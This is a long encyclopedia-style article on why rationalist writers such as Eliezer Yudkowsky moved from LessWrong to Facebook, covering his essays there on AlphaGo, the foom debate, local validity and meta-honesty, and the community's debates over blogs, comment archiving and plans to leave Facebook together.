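# Facebook as a rationalist venue: Yudkowsky's posts and community groups

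## Why discussion moved from LessWrong to Facebook, 2013–2016

The rationalist community is a loose network of people and local groups interested in reasoning well and in the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. It formed around LessWrong, a public forum that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009, and for several years members published most of their writing for one another there. After about 2013, many of the best-known writers moved to personal blogs, Tumblr, and Facebook. Members called this the diaspora. On Facebook, Yudkowsky published long pieces on his personal profile, and local groups arranged events and talked.

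Yudkowsky, a writer and AI researcher, helped start the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the safety of advanced AI. He found his first large readership on Overcoming Bias, a blog that the economist Robin Hanson began in November 2006. Yudkowsky wrote the Sequences there, a long series of essays on rationality. According to the *Timeline of the rationality community*, a compilation that Issa Rice began, he started LessWrong in February 2009, using his Overcoming Bias posts as its first material. People who wanted to write for Overcoming Bias had to email Hanson in the hope of being published, but LessWrong members could post directly and readers voted on the posts.

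Scott Alexander, the forum's other well-known essayist, who wrote there as Yvain, started his own blog, Slate Star Codex, in February 2013. By then Yudkowsky was dividing his time between MIRI and a serial novel, *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, which ran until March 2015. In 2013 he told LessWrong's members that he was posting more and more of his thoughts on Facebook.

### How members explained the decline

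Vaniver, a pseudonymous long-standing member, wrote the fullest diagnosis from the period in his post *LessWrong 2.0* (2015). He had talked to many of the prominent posters who had left, and had secured promises of help from MIRI and from Trike Apps, the company that maintained the site's code. By his account, people were already describing a decline in 2013, but he thought it harmless until 2014.

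One member he quoted had checked the forum's list of top contributors and found that only seven people had earned more than 100 karma (points from readers' votes) in the previous thirty days, and that 58 points were enough to make the top fifteen. On Tumblr, Alexander described the people who remained as "a pack of unquiet spirits" haunting a site its founders had abandoned.

Vaniver gave several reasons for LessWrong's decline, most of which faulted no one. The site had served its purpose by winning MIRI funding and publicity, so Yudkowsky could do research instead of writing to attract support. Readers who came to improve their thinking eventually had to stop reading about it. Once the main points about rationality had been written up, members no longer knew what belonged on the site, so they wrote less, and fewer people visited. The causes that drew recruits from LessWrong contributed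 little writing in return. Vaniver also thought writers benefited from having their own sites, since outsiders could link to Alexander's one-man blog more safely than to a forum with a reputation.

The post hardly mentions unpleasantness. Vaniver conceded in the comments that tone was a huge reason people left, and said he had given it little space because he thought the fix was routine. Other participants disagreed about what had gone wrong. A former top-ten contributor said he had left because the posts got worse, and proposed that editors choose one good post each week. Another member recalled Yudkowsky and other major contributors complaining in person that the forum had become unpleasantly nitpicky, and that a famous author attracted people who hoped to gain status by making him look stupid. Both accounts are recollections, and both may be right.

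Alicorn, another well-known member, explained that people who live among rationalists can raise an idea at a party or with their roommates, without having to write an essay and defend where on the site they posted it. Alicorn still wanted an outlet for such ideas where one-paragraph posts were normal and authors had some power to veto comments. Facebook already offered something close to this.

### What happened to a post on each site

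LessWrong ran on a modified version of the software behind the link-sharing site Reddit. Writers first chose between two sections, Main for substantial pieces and Discussion for the rest, and many people were unsure which section, if either, a given idea deserved. Readers voted posts up or down anonymously. The total appeared publicly beside the post and counted towards the author's karma. Each vote in Main counted ten times, so a badly received essay there could lose its author a lot of karma. Members commented in nested threads and voted on the comments too. An author who disliked a comment could reply to it or vote it down, like any other reader, but only a moderator could remove it.

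This system let readers go straight to the best-rated comments among several hundred, but it was also open to abuse. The *Timeline of the rationality community* records that moderators banned the user Eugine_Nier in July 2014 for mass-downvoting other members, banned VoiceOfRa in December 2015 for retributive downvoting, and temporarily disabled downvoting a year later.

Facebook is organized around personal profiles. A profile's owner decides who can see each post, and strangers can follow the profile to read its public posts without becoming the owner's friends. There are no sections to choose from and no downvotes. Readers can comment on a post and can "like" posts or comments under their own names. The owner can delete any comment and block people from taking part. A Facebook group is a shared page with its own members, and its administrators have similar control over what appears there.

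In the discussion of *Don't Use Facebook Blocking*, one participant pointed out that a blocked person can still read the comments on a public post by logging out. This matters little to a writer with a public following, who usually blocks people to stop their replies rather than to keep them from reading.

The profile's owner has much less say over who actually sees a post. Software selects and orders the posts each user sees in the News Feed, Facebook's main page, and members commenting on *LessWrong 2.0* complained that it might never show them something they wanted to read. A reader could ask for notifications about one person's posts or switch the feed to "recent first", though the member who explained the switch guessed that Facebook still filtered the result. Facebook could also show a reader's comment to all that reader's friends, and one member described a friend from middle school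 who kept joining conversations with rationalists and making unhelpful comments.

Facebook was poorly suited to long arguments. Replies nested only two levels deep, and comments loaded in small batches, so a browser's search missed most of them. Each comment did have its own permanent link, which several of the people complaining had not known.

### Yudkowsky's own account

Yudkowsky gave his clearest explanation in a comment under Luke Muehlhauser's *Engaging Intellectual Elites at Less Wrong* (2013), a post that asked which changes to the site's code might persuade accomplished thinkers to take part. He called his reason very simple. If he disliked a comment on Facebook, he clicked a button "and then it's gone without a trace." The attribution to Yudkowsky is secure enough, since a later comment in the thread credits the statement to "Eliezer" and a direct reply mentions following the writer's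 Facebook posts.

He said that able people in general will leave a forum that makes them wade through "dreck", because they have mailing lists and friends who give them good conversation without it. He added that many academics hold views about censorship that would stop them from deleting anything, so they go somewhere more selective instead. He therefore wanted somebody other than the author to be able to delete things too, and he wondered whether a less democratic karma system might do the same job. Facebook, he wrote, offered a pleasant experience in the short term, but not the continuing gains to people's lives that would make them stay.

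Yudkowsky had long held this opinion. In *Well-Kept Gardens Die By Pacifism* (2009), he wrote that a forum's decay begins with one fool, whose comments lower the level of discussion and make the forum less attractive to good newcomers. In another LessWrong thread, he traced the feeling to his time on Overcoming Bias, where a commenter called Caledonian followed his posts with hostile replies. He tried to talk himself out of minding and asked other readers to stop responding. Neither worked, so he began deleting the comments, expecting that he would otherwise stop writing. In the same thread, he suggested that LessWrong let every author delete replies, as Facebook did, but said there was nobody to program it. One member called the suggestion a terrible idea that would reward authors for silencing dissent. LessWrong later gave authors with enough karma a version of this power, as *[Meta] New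 moderation tools and moderation guidelines* records.

In 2015, a LessWrong member gave a second version of Yudkowsky's reasons, recalling that he had said "somewhere" that the forum dragged him into endless point-scoring arguments, while on Facebook he could just block tiresome commenters. The member phrased this as a question and gave no link. The account fits the 2013 statement well, but the detail about point-scoring rests on one person's memory. Another member in the same exchange added that if Yudkowsky banned somebody on LessWrong, there would be a storm of criticism.

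In a reply to Yudkowsky under *Engaging Intellectual Elites at Less Wrong*, one of his followers said that LessWrong's comments were better and easier to navigate than those on his Facebook posts, even though he had presumably deleted the worst of the Facebook comments. The follower suggested that their experiences differed because voting helps people who read only the top comments, whereas Yudkowsky was reading all the replies to his own posts. A low score spares other readers a bad comment, but the post's author has already seen it. Deleting the comment at least prevents the argument that would follow, and blocking the commenter prevents further comments.

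### Whether a blog would have done as well

Control over comments is a good reason to leave a forum but a weaker reason to choose Facebook, because bloggers can delete comments too, and Alexander had shown that a rationalist writer could bring many readers to a blog.

Said Achmiz, a LessWrong user, made this objection some time after the forum's 2017 relaunch. He accepted that Yudkowsky might want to reach people on Facebook, but argued that Yudkowsky could do so by publishing on a blog and sharing each piece to his profile. Yudkowsky would then control an open archive of his writing, and could easily leave Facebook or return to it later. Achmiz could not believe that technical difficulty was the obstacle, since plenty of people, himself included, would have set up the blog for free.

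Another user gave him several reasons, the first being that Facebook users read what is in their feed and rarely click through, so a link loses most of its audience. Achmiz replied that Yudkowsky could paste the full text into Facebook. That solves the problem, because people reading the feed would see exactly what they saw before.

The same user argued that a blog would make blocking harder, since Yudkowsky would have to require every commenter to register. Achmiz proposed accepting only Facebook logins, or closing the blog's comments and sending everyone to the Facebook post. Closing the comments is enough by itself, because Yudkowsky keeps the moderation he already had without any extra work.

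A full-text copy does less to change where people comment. The other user observed that even when rationalists kept blogs, the substantive discussion often happened on the matching Facebook post. Achmiz thought this was a pity but no argument against archiving the posts themselves. He is right about the posts, but the discussion would still be on Facebook, where it is hard to find again. Software could reduce the problem. Jeff Kaufman, a blogger in the community, had his site display the Facebook comments beneath each entry. But another member who considered this method said it does not show blog readers' comments to people on Facebook, so the conversation would remain split.

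In the last reply, the user argued that Facebook's small text box, plain type and cluttered page led readers to judge a post as a casual effort, which made it possible to write things that would otherwise go unwritten. Achmiz suspected that this explanation was made up after the fact, and added that a blog could adopt a similar design. Nobody in the exchange had evidence beyond their own habits. But in 2015, before Achmiz objected, a commenter on *LessWrong 2.0* had already listed low thresholds first among the reasons for posting to Facebook, where an odd thought and a big essay were equally acceptable and nobody expected a writer to have friends review a draft. Copying the full text elsewhere solves this only if the writer composes on Facebook and someone else moves the text afterwards. Even then, a writer who knows that every remark will be permanently archived may start to polish.

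Achmiz concluded that Yudkowsky either did not care about the advantages of a blog or, more likely, had never thought about the matter. A reader pointed him to Yudkowsky's own explanation, but it did not change his mind. His opponent thought Yudkowsky was unlikely to have ended up on Facebook by accident, since he had already used a Tumblr, a personal site and two group blogs. That history suggests a preference for Facebook, but it does not show which features he preferred. In his 2013 comment, Yudkowsky discussed making comments vanish and did not mention the feed's audience or the small text box. A mirror like Kaufman's could work against that aim unless it also removed its copy of every comment he deleted.

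## What Yudkowsky published on Facebook, and which posts became essays elsewhere

*Eliezer Yudkowsky's non-sequence posts on LessWrong*, a dated list by riceissa, shows 21 posts between January and mid-September 2013 and only two in the next four years. Yudkowsky resumed posting in October 2017, and several of the essays he published on LessWrong over the following year had first appeared on Facebook.

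Yudkowsky's Facebook writing ranged from passing remarks to essays of several thousand words. In October 2013, according to Open Philanthropy's *conversation about MIRI strategy*, he planned to describe as quickly as possible the open problems in making AI friendly to humans, "maybe on Facebook for the first draft."

In August 2016 Yudkowsky commented on Facebook about a blogger's essay against "steelmanning", which means constructing the best version of an opponent's argument. He thought steelmanning was a poor way to understand people, because their real argument may be better than the one you construct for them. He preferred trying to state their view so well that they would think you shared it. He made the point again in a private thread in February 2017. Both remarks are public only because a LessWrong user pasted them into a comment.

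He also wrote about the news. When he posted *Catalonia and the Overton Window* (2017) on LessWrong, one reader objected that it did not belong on the site, and another said it resembled his recent Facebook posts. There is no evidence that the piece began on Facebook.

### The match with Lee Sedol

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, won four of five games of Go against Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest professionals. Yudkowsky wrote a long post after the second game and published it on Facebook while AlphaGo was winning the third. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technology, reposted it as *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins* (2016).

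Professionals who analyzed the first two games thought Lee had been doing well until the play turned against him. Yudkowsky suspected they had misread the board. AlphaGo chose the moves that gave it the best chance of winning by any margin, so it did not need to build up the visible lead in territory that human players aim for. He took this as a small example of a general danger. A program that optimizes hard for one goal will drop whatever people merely associate with that goal, and its opponents may not know they are losing until the end.

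He then considered how an observer should judge a stronger player. If you think move X is best and AlphaGo plays Y, he argued, you should conclude that you overrated X or underrated Y. He compared thinking you can spot its mistakes to thinking you can predict share prices by eye. You may not recognize a winning plan even when you see it. Someone in the 11th century who saw the design for an air conditioner would dismiss it, because nobody then knew how pressure and heat are related.

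Yudkowsky inferred that AI passes through the human range quickly, pointing to the five months between AlphaGo's victory over the European champion in October 2015 and its match with Lee. The AI researcher Andrew Ng had likened worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, and Yudkowsky joked that Mars had gone from its first settler to overcrowding in five months. He estimated that programs had been about as good as the best human players for "a week in late January". During the first game he had tweeted that a narrow result would surprise him most, and the final score of 4–1 is consistent with that.

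The post also reopened Yudkowsky's 2008 debate with Hanson over whether a single AI project could improve so fast that it overtook the rest of the world, a scenario they called "foom". Hanson expected many firms to advance together by trading specialized components and accumulated knowledge. Yudkowsky expected a few deep insights to put one team far ahead, and he thought DeepMind had just done this on a small scale. As far as he knew, DeepMind had bought nothing from the companies that sold Go programs, and AlphaGo's core resembled the general learning method that DeepMind had already used to master dozens of Atari games.

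Then Lee won the fourth game. Yudkowsky added a note saying that the loss had at least partly invalidated the post and that a few of AlphaGo's stupid-looking moves really were stupid. He described the program as probably "superhuman with bugs" and conceded that people might be able to find and exploit a machine's flaws for longer than he had thought. In Go they still could in 2023, when an amateur, Kellin Pelrine, won 14 of 15 games against KataGo, a program much stronger than any professional, by exploiting a blind spot that other software had found. Yudkowsky's advice to distrust your own judgement works only if you know that the program has no such weakness, and a few victories cannot establish that.

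Hanson argued with Yudkowsky in the Facebook comments, then set out his view on Overcoming Bias in *How Different AGI Software* (2016). A firm's product can improve in big jumps, he wrote, because one secretive team may have a very good idea, while a nation's economy grows more smoothly because it adds up the work of many teams that borrow from each other. He thought AlphaGo was like a firm's product, but that an AI able to do nearly every mental task that matters to an economy would be more like a nation's economy. He therefore saw AlphaGo's jump as little evidence about how such an AI would arrive. He asked believers in foom to collect data on software projects and show that some class of AI programs produces unusually large and general gains. He did not put the chance of foom at zero, but thought it had received too much attention.

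In LessWrong's own discussion of the match, *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol*, one commenter thought Yudkowsky had probably been wrong to bet against neural networks, the technique behind AlphaGo, and asked whether MIRI should rethink its approach.

### AlphaGo Zero

In October 2017 DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go without studying any human games. It reached a superhuman level after three days of playing itself, and it beat the version that had defeated Lee 100 games to none. It ran on four of Google's specialized chips, while the older version had used 48. DeepMind also simplified the design by using one network, instead of two, to propose moves and judge positions.

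Yudkowsky responded on Facebook, and MIRI published the text as *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017). He understood Hanson to be arguing that accumulated human knowledge would prevent any one system from racing ahead in many fields at once. But AlphaGo Zero played better without centuries of human Go knowledge. He also noted that in two years Go programs had gone from never threatening professionals to being too strong for them to compete with, although none of the programs had redesigned itself. His 2008 case had rested mostly on self-improvement, and he now thought that capability could rise sharply without it.

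He anticipated the objection that Go is a closed system in which a program can generate its own practice. He replied that people had the same rules and still needed centuries. If we are protected because the real world contains facts that even a very fast learner cannot pick up quickly, he argued, somebody should write that assumption down and watch for evidence against it. He admitted that he had not predicted AlphaGo and had lost money betting against its rate of progress, because reality had turned out more extreme than his side of the debate.

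Hanson replied on Facebook, and again on LessWrong after Yudkowsky's text appeared there. Computer scientists have long had simple tools that beat people at narrow tasks, such as sorting a list, and Hanson considered AlphaGo Zero another such tool. Programmers solve most problems by combining many simple tools, and put most of their effort into managing the complexity. He therefore saw no reason to think that whoever found the last tool would overtake everybody else.

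One reader agreed that the evidence for Yudkowsky was weak but said that Hanson was treating it as zero. Earlier game-playing programs had relied on complicated combinations of parts, some of which the new design had made unnecessary. Another reader, who leaned towards Hanson, said he would move towards Yudkowsky's view if long-run data showed AI systems becoming more capable without becoming more complex.

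Progress since then has partly met that test. Developers have made language models far more capable largely by training similar designs on more data with more computing power, and the same general models now write software and prove theorems. Yudkowsky later wrote that he had been unpleasantly surprised by how little architectural complexity such systems needed. He added that this made it more plausible that AI would spend some time at interesting levels short of superintelligence, which his original argument had not led him to expect. Hanson's view has held up better on other points. Language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, and several companies have systems of similar strength. But AI does a growing share of the research at those companies, so a foom remains possible.

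### "Local Validity"

Yudkowsky posted *Local Validity as a Key to Sanity and Civilization* on LessWrong in April 2018, with a note that he had cross-posted it from Facebook. The essay begins with mathematics, where a step in a proof is locally valid if it can only lead from true statements to other true statements. You may always infer 2x = 2y from x = y, but you may not infer y = z from xy = xz, because if x is 0, then y could be 4 and z could be 17. You can check either step without knowing whether you like the theorem at the end.

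Ordinary arguments work the same way, so there are bad arguments for true conclusions. Yudkowsky's example was a person who accepts the scientific consensus on global warming but winces when somebody cites one very hot day as proof. Some people would excuse the argument because that day was part of a real trend. Others would notice that they would laugh at somebody who cited a single cold day as evidence against warming, and would reject both arguments. Yudkowsky said he would pay at least 5% more for a used car from someone in the second group.

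He then extended the idea to law. Suppose two people who cheat each other get 2 points each, and neither can do better by turning honest alone (a Nash equilibrium). If each gives up 0.1 points for enforcement, both can cooperate safely and get 2.9. The arrangement lasts only while both believe the enforcer will punish either of them for the same offence. Once people think judges look first at who will be hurt by a ruling, they have good reason to go back to cheating. In his view, most of the rules that hold a community together are unwritten, so they have to be simple enough for members to check for themselves.

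Yudkowsky feared that people were losing this sense of fairness, and he called the loss "memetic collapse". He mentioned a potential juror in the trial of the businessman Martin Shkreli who offered to be fair to one side but not the other. He contrasted the juror with a quote from a 1962 science fiction novel in which the characters treat an impartial judge as ordinary. He blamed social media for showing people endless examples of the other side breaking the rules.

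The main objection on LessWrong was that Yudkowsky broke his own rule in this part of the essay. A commenter asked how he could reject one hot day as evidence of global warming and then use a few old stories as evidence that respect for fairness had declined. A defender answered that writers may state beliefs without giving all their evidence, and that a proper case for memetic collapse would have taken much more space. The critic replied that the same defence could be used for any claim, and doubted that the defender would let an opponent use it.

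The critic was right about the historical claim, which the essay supports with little more than anecdotes, but the account of valid steps does not depend on that claim. Another reader wished that Yudkowsky had published the two halves separately, so that people could link to the first without the speculation about law. A third made the useful point that when someone exposes a bad argument for something you believe, you should lose confidence only to the extent that you relied on that argument.

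LessWrong members went on using "local validity" as a standard term. The LessWrong MoreAudible Podcast released a reading of the essay in October 2022.

### "Clickbait" and "Meta-Honesty"

On Facebook, Yudkowsky had already argued more fully that culture was declining, but the post did not appear on LessWrong until November 2018, seven months after "Local Validity". *Is Clickbait Destroying Our General Intelligence?* (2018) argues that mild competition on an imperfect measure can be healthy, while fierce competition is harmful. Scientists under a little pressure to publish may do more interesting work, but under extreme pressure they think only about publishing. Yudkowsky suspected the internet had done something similar to ideas. Magazines in the 1950s could sometimes present a complicated issue as complicated, because they weren't competing for readers with many blogs that offered a more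 flattering version.

He thought the damage might extend to reasoning. People learn some of their thinking habits, such as answering a careful argument with care, from those around them, and he worried that a generation raised on viral content would not learn them. His evidence was again personal. He had grown up on his parents' old science fiction, and he believed anyone who had watched online discussion between 2002 and 2017 could see the decline.

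Several readers accepted the decline but explained it differently. One suggested that the internet had given a voice to people who would never have got a letter into a newspaper. Three days later, *Clickbait might not be destroying our general Intelligence* (2018) argued that ideas had competed about as hard in the 1950s, when people socialized as much as they do now. It attributed the decline instead to a change in whom people talk to, from mostly their neighbours to like-minded strangers around the world. All of these explanations predict that discussion would get worse, so observing the decline cannot show which is correct. In LessWrong's review of the best posts of 2018, two of the members who nominated the "Clickbait" essay said they wanted somebody to test its claims.

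*Meta-Honesty* (2018), another essay that Yudkowsky marked as a cross-post from Facebook, is about when an honest person may lie. He made a habit of never saying anything literally false. He had not recommended this to others, because it takes quick wits to find a true answer to "How are you?" on a bad day. The habit also fails in extreme cases, since nearly everyone agrees that you should lie to Nazis who ask whether you are hiding Jews in the attic.

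One alternative is to refuse to confirm or deny anything. But a refusal gives nothing away only if you also refuse when you have nothing to hide, and then you could hardly answer any question about your life. Yudkowsky's proposed rule is to be at least as honest as an unusually honest person, and to answer with complete honesty if somebody asks in what hypothetical circumstances you would lie. The person asking should avoid probing whether you are in such circumstances now.

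Suppose a friend who knows your answers asks what you did last night, and you say you stayed at home. The friend can rule out a trip to the cinema, because you would not lie about that. They can also rule out a secret date, if you have said you would decline to answer rather than lie about one. They cannot rule out that you were hiding a fugitive. Yudkowsky insisted that the rule does not permit anyone to lie more, since you must be willing to defend each exception in public. The rule still depends on trust, because a dishonest person could also lie about the hypothetical cases.

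In his 2019 review of "Meta-Honesty", which began on Facebook, Ben Pace valued the rule as a way for people to compare where they would draw the line. Zack Davis, another LessWrong writer, answered the essay with a full-length post on the site, one of the most detailed replies it received.

### What survives in public

| Piece | Public copies | Known differences from Facebook |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo and Lee Sedol | Future of Life Institute, March 2016 | Includes Yudkowsky's later notes on the fourth game |
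| AlphaGo Zero | MIRI and LessWrong, October 2017 | Omits Hanson's replies |
| "Local Validity" | LessWrong, April 2018; podcast, October 2022 | None stated |
| "Meta-Honesty" | LessWrong, May 2018 | None stated |
| "Clickbait" | LessWrong, November 2018 | One section appears as a comment instead |

Yudkowsky posted the LessWrong copies himself. He cut a section from "Clickbait" that explains why he thought culturally transmitted thinking skills would be only a small part of the work of building a general AI. He may have already cut it from the Facebook version. A LessWrong reader who recognized the essay said the cross-post came more than a year after the original.

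None of these copies includes the Facebook comments. The LessWrong versions drew new discussions, some of them long. Hanson noted that Yudkowsky had reposted the AlphaGo Zero piece without Hanson's responses, so he wrote another reply. He dated the Facebook original to October 17, 2017, but was probably off by a day or so, since DeepMind announced the program on October 18. Hanson's 2016 blog post gives the position he held after arguing with Yudkowsky on Facebook, but leaves out what Yudkowsky said.

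## Rationalist Facebook groups and the campaign to leave Facebook, 2014–2019

While Yudkowsky wrote for his followers, other rationalists used Facebook groups for practical matters. LessWrong had a group, and Yudkowsky occasionally banned people from it for low-quality posts. The San Francisco Bay Area, where many rationalists live, had groups for events, housing and general talk. People could advertise a spare room or a party there to others who already checked Facebook for other reasons.

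The same response was hard to get elsewhere. One organizer had tried to coordinate projects through email lists and Slack, a workplace chat service, and found that inactive lists and chats generally stayed inactive.

Some groups served particular projects. In *Is there an assurance contract website in work*, a 2019 LessWrong discussion, a member announced a public Facebook group for coordinating and funding projects connected with LessWrong and effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Yoav Ravid, who started the discussion, replied that he did not use Facebook and asked to hear about anything major. The group's founder promised to report back but said they might forget. The founder had chosen Facebook because it let them start faster, but did not think a Facebook group would be sustainable if the idea grew.

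Facebook worked well for single events but badly for regular meetups. A LessWrong member complained that its search listed events in no sensible order, and that an event's page did not show whether the event belonged to a series or was the latest one. Facebook also limited how many people an organizer could invite, even among those who followed the organizer's page, so some people did not get invitations and had to use the search.

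One of the people running the relaunched LessWrong thought rationalists might be able to preserve their habits of discussion on Facebook, but doubted they could have developed them there. One reason was that Facebook could not keep a group's rules visible below a comment.

### The case for one shared conversation

Anna Salamon, a co-founder of the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs reasoning workshops, made the best-known argument against the diaspora in *On the importance of Less Wrong, or another single conversational locus* (2016). She believed the community had a real chance of helping humanity survive, partly through work on AI safety, but only if its members could build on one another's thinking.

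She agreed that people were still writing good posts, but said they had lost a conversation, meaning a place where people reply to one another, share a vocabulary and rely on arguments the group has already accepted. When someone points out an error there, others either correct it or answer the objection. This works only if people can assume that everyone has read the same things. She wrote that at a gathering of five rationalists in 2016, nobody could assume the other four had read a particular post.

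If someone refutes a popular argument in a Facebook thread, another writer can repeat it on a blog a month later without objection, because the blog's readers may never have seen the thread. On a forum that they all read, somebody would probably bring up the refutation. Sarah Constantin, another writer in the community, also called for a return to public discussion that year.

The first commenter to reply to Salamon wanted a shared conversation but doubted that LessWrong should host it. The commenter argued that strong writers like their independence, and that LessWrong had lost Robin Hanson from the start by insisting on hosting everything it discussed. The commenter suggested a site like Hacker News, where members post and discuss links to articles published anywhere. Salamon's argument allows for this, since people can share a reading list without publishing in the same place. But a link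 to a Facebook post works only for people the author has allowed to see the post.

Other commenters disagreed about how much a shared set of posts had helped. One missed being able to tell newcomers to read the Sequences instead of debating whether anything is real. Another replied that people who followed this advice too often found their own objection in the comments under the old posts, still unanswered. Salamon's proposal could have the same problem. People who have all read the same posts can also share the posts' mistakes, so her requirement that people answer objections matters as much as the common reading.

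### Mowshowitz's advice

In April 2017 the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz urged the community to mostly stop using Facebook, in a series of posts called "Against Facebook". He thought the site's interests were opposed to those of its users, and that the News Feed encouraged people to keep checking for fear of missing something.

His most original complaint was that people assume others have seen what is posted on Facebook. Friends expected him to know about anything important there, sometimes after he had told them repeatedly that he never looked at it. Even regular users might never have seen a given post, because the software had left it out of their feeds, and they could not tell what was missing.

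He also objected that Facebook made it hard to catch up on posts later. Twitter at the time showed posts in strict chronological order, so readers could scroll down to where they had stopped. On Facebook, finding what you had missed took a lot of time. Another member later said that a friend had wanted to show someone one of the member's Facebook posts but gave up because it was too annoying to look for. Mowshowitz wanted anything of lasting use posted where others could find it, refer to it and build on it.

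He gave each kind of communication its own place:

| Purpose | Where Mowshowitz would put it |
|---|---|
| Talking in real time | In person if possible, then by video or phone, then by email, text or messenger |
| Telling people something they need to know | Email |
| Public writing that will matter in a week | A blog, or a community blog for suitable long pieces |
| Following other writers | An RSS reader, which collects new posts from sites the reader chooses |
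| Small remarks and quick exchanges | Twitter, if wanted |
| Events, contact details and private messages | Facebook |

Under the rule for email, the recipient is at fault for not reading a message within a reasonable time after it reaches their inbox, and the sender is at fault if it never arrives. Mowshowitz wanted organizers to email their guests even when the event had a Facebook page. People could still post links to their own writing on Facebook, though he told them to feel bad about it.

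Blogs and RSS readers make it easy to find old work and to know exactly what you have read. They do much less to help you find out what anyone else has read, which was Salamon's concern. Five people who follow different sets of blogs would still have this problem at the gathering she imagined. Mowshowitz's advice to put long pieces on community blogs comes closer to what she wanted.

### What Facebook did better

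*On Social Spaces* (2017), a reply on the blog Particular Virtue, agreed with Mowshowitz that Facebook's incentives were bad and that more people should start blogs. The blogger's main objection was that blogs and public Twitter accounts left no room for things people wanted only their friends to see. The blogger considered the lack of a search function an advantage for such posts, not wanting a conservative uncle to find a remark ten minutes later or a hostile stranger to find it in ten years. Twitter users could hide their accounts, but as far as the blogger knew, they could not choose which followers saw which posts, unlike Facebook users.

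The reply had begun as a Facebook comment, and the blogger doubted they would have thought to write it otherwise. Like Achmiz's opponent, the blogger found Facebook's small text box less daunting than a blog. Several friendships had grown closer through Facebook conversations that the blogger could not have had in public. Requiring all serious thought to go on blogs may therefore lose some of it, because people often don't know an idea is worth a blog post until they have tried it out on friends.

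Mowshowitz conceded much of this in the comments, accepting that Facebook was still the only option for some casual and private talk. He said he respected people who used it purely for that, but he considered a post to hundreds or thousands of friends basically public. Outside small secret groups, he would not write anything there that he would mind seeing in a public forum. The blogger answered that they posted mostly to a hand-picked list of friends, and worried less about strangers than about relatives and former teachers. Facebook's settings can address that worry by hiding posts from particular people, but they cannot stop a friend from copying a post.

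In 2019, after another post by Mowshowitz, somebody asked whether effective altruists should leave Facebook together. One member replied that many people make plans and spend time with friends there, and would be less likely to stay with the movement if it mostly disappeared from the site. The member added that if the main groups closed, someone searching for effective altruism might find a joke group instead. The member had seen quarrels in the groups, but rarely any worse than the most awkward ones in person, and thought real names helped keep people civil.

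Two people in that discussion blocked the News Feed and kept using the rest of the site. One had done so for over a year without wanting the feed back. Blocking it addresses Mowshowitz's complaint about wasted time but worsens the other problem he raised, because friends have even less reason to assume a post has reached everybody.

### Kaufman's copied comments

As a compromise, Jeff Kaufman let people discuss his blog entries on Facebook and copied their comments to a page anyone could read. He had long posted his entries to Facebook and used the threads there as his comment section, but he grew annoyed that this split the discussion. *External Comment Integration* (2011) describes his first solution. When somebody opened a blog entry, a small program fetched the comments from the matching Facebook post and inserted them below the text, so readers did not need a Facebook account to see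 them.

Kaufman explained in *Comments Are Now First Names* (2014) that Google had begun to index the copied comments, so they appeared in searches for the commenters' names. Some commenters were surprised to find their words outside Facebook, although the original threads were public. Kaufman had always removed people's comments from his site if they asked, and he began showing only first names by default.

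Facebook then made copying comments harder by restricting outside programs after the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained the data of millions of users. *Reworking Facebook Comment Inclusion* explains that this broke Kaufman's method, so he switched to software that read the public page as a visitor would. The restrictions also affected Bridgy, a tool that copied comments back to many people's websites. According to *Turning off Facebook for Bridgy*, the tool could still read comments by its own users, but these were a tiny fraction of what it had copied before.

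Kaufman's new method broke after about a year. He rebuilt it in 2019 and reported in *Comments are back!* (2019) that Facebook comments now took weeks to appear, while LessWrong comments arrived very quickly because that site provided a supported way to fetch them. By *Exporting Facebook Comments, Again* (2024), he needed another program, which recovered missing comments back to June 2019 but left out their dates and links. He described such programs as brittle because they depend on details of Facebook's pages that the company can change at any time.

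The copying also went in only one direction. IndieWeb, a community of people who publish on their own websites, noted that Facebook's interface let outside software send in posts but not comments. Facebook offered website owners its own comment button, but Le and Lin (2025) announced in *Platform Evolution* that Facebook would discontinue it on February 10, 2026.

Kaufman showed that one determined programmer could save most of a discussion. By December 2024, his archive was complete enough that he could use it in *Commenting Patterns by Platform* to compare the replies he had received on four sites. But few people would maintain such a program for more than a decade, and copying does not help with posts that only friends can see.

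### A pledge to leave together

Other members wanted the whole community to leave Facebook together. They took the idea from Yudkowsky's 2017 book *Inadequate Equilibria*, about bad arrangements that persist because nobody gains by abandoning them alone. *Kickstarter for Coordinated Action*, a LessWrong series on the idea, quotes a passage in which a visitor from another civilization describes a tool that everyone there uses. Its users promise to act at a certain time if enough others promise too, which economists call an assurance contract. The visitor translates the tool's name as "Kickstarter", after the site that charges a project's backers only if the project reaches its funding goal.

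Suppose a group has 101 members, and each gets 1 point of benefit for every other member they can talk to on Facebook, or 100 points in total. A new forum would give each of them 1.5 points for every other member there, so if they all moved, everyone would get 150. But anyone who moved alone would get nothing, so they all stay.

Now each person can sign a promise to move if at least 67 others do. If only 50 people sign, nobody moves or loses anything. If 68 sign, each of them has 67 people to talk to on the forum and gets 100.5 points, slightly more than before. The remaining 33 have only one another on Facebook, and can get many more points by moving too.

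Someone built a simple tool through which rationalists could agree to leave Facebook if enough others joined them. A participant in *Is there an assurance contract website in work* remembered that someone, perhaps Yudkowsky, had offered around $200 for it. That was enough for a bare-bones version but not for full development, and few people heard about it. One LessWrong member took the failure as a sign of serious flaws in the community. Another thought it lacked a leader, arguing that great projects succeed when a few people with a vision attract others. The small budget seems enough to explain the lack of polish and publicity.

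The main problem was that the pledge did not specify where everyone should go, and more money would not have solved that. If the 68 people in the example leave Facebook and split evenly between two new forums, each person has 33 others to talk to and gets 49.5 points, about half what they had before.

People in the discussion also wanted two features that the tool lacked. The first was a deposit that signers would get back only after keeping their promise. If 20 of the 68 signers stay on Facebook, the 48 who leave get 70.5 points each. The second was control over who could sign. One participant said they wanted only their friends to quit Facebook, not a million strangers. If 30 of the 68 signers are strangers, the group's own members get 55.5 points.

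General websites for such pledges existed, but they had not caught on either. PledgeBank had closed in 2015, and a member who looked at another site, CollAction, found about six projects, many of which read like advertisements. The member thought the problem might be a lack of good uses rather than a lack of software. Ravid disagreed and said he could easily think of more than a dozen uses.

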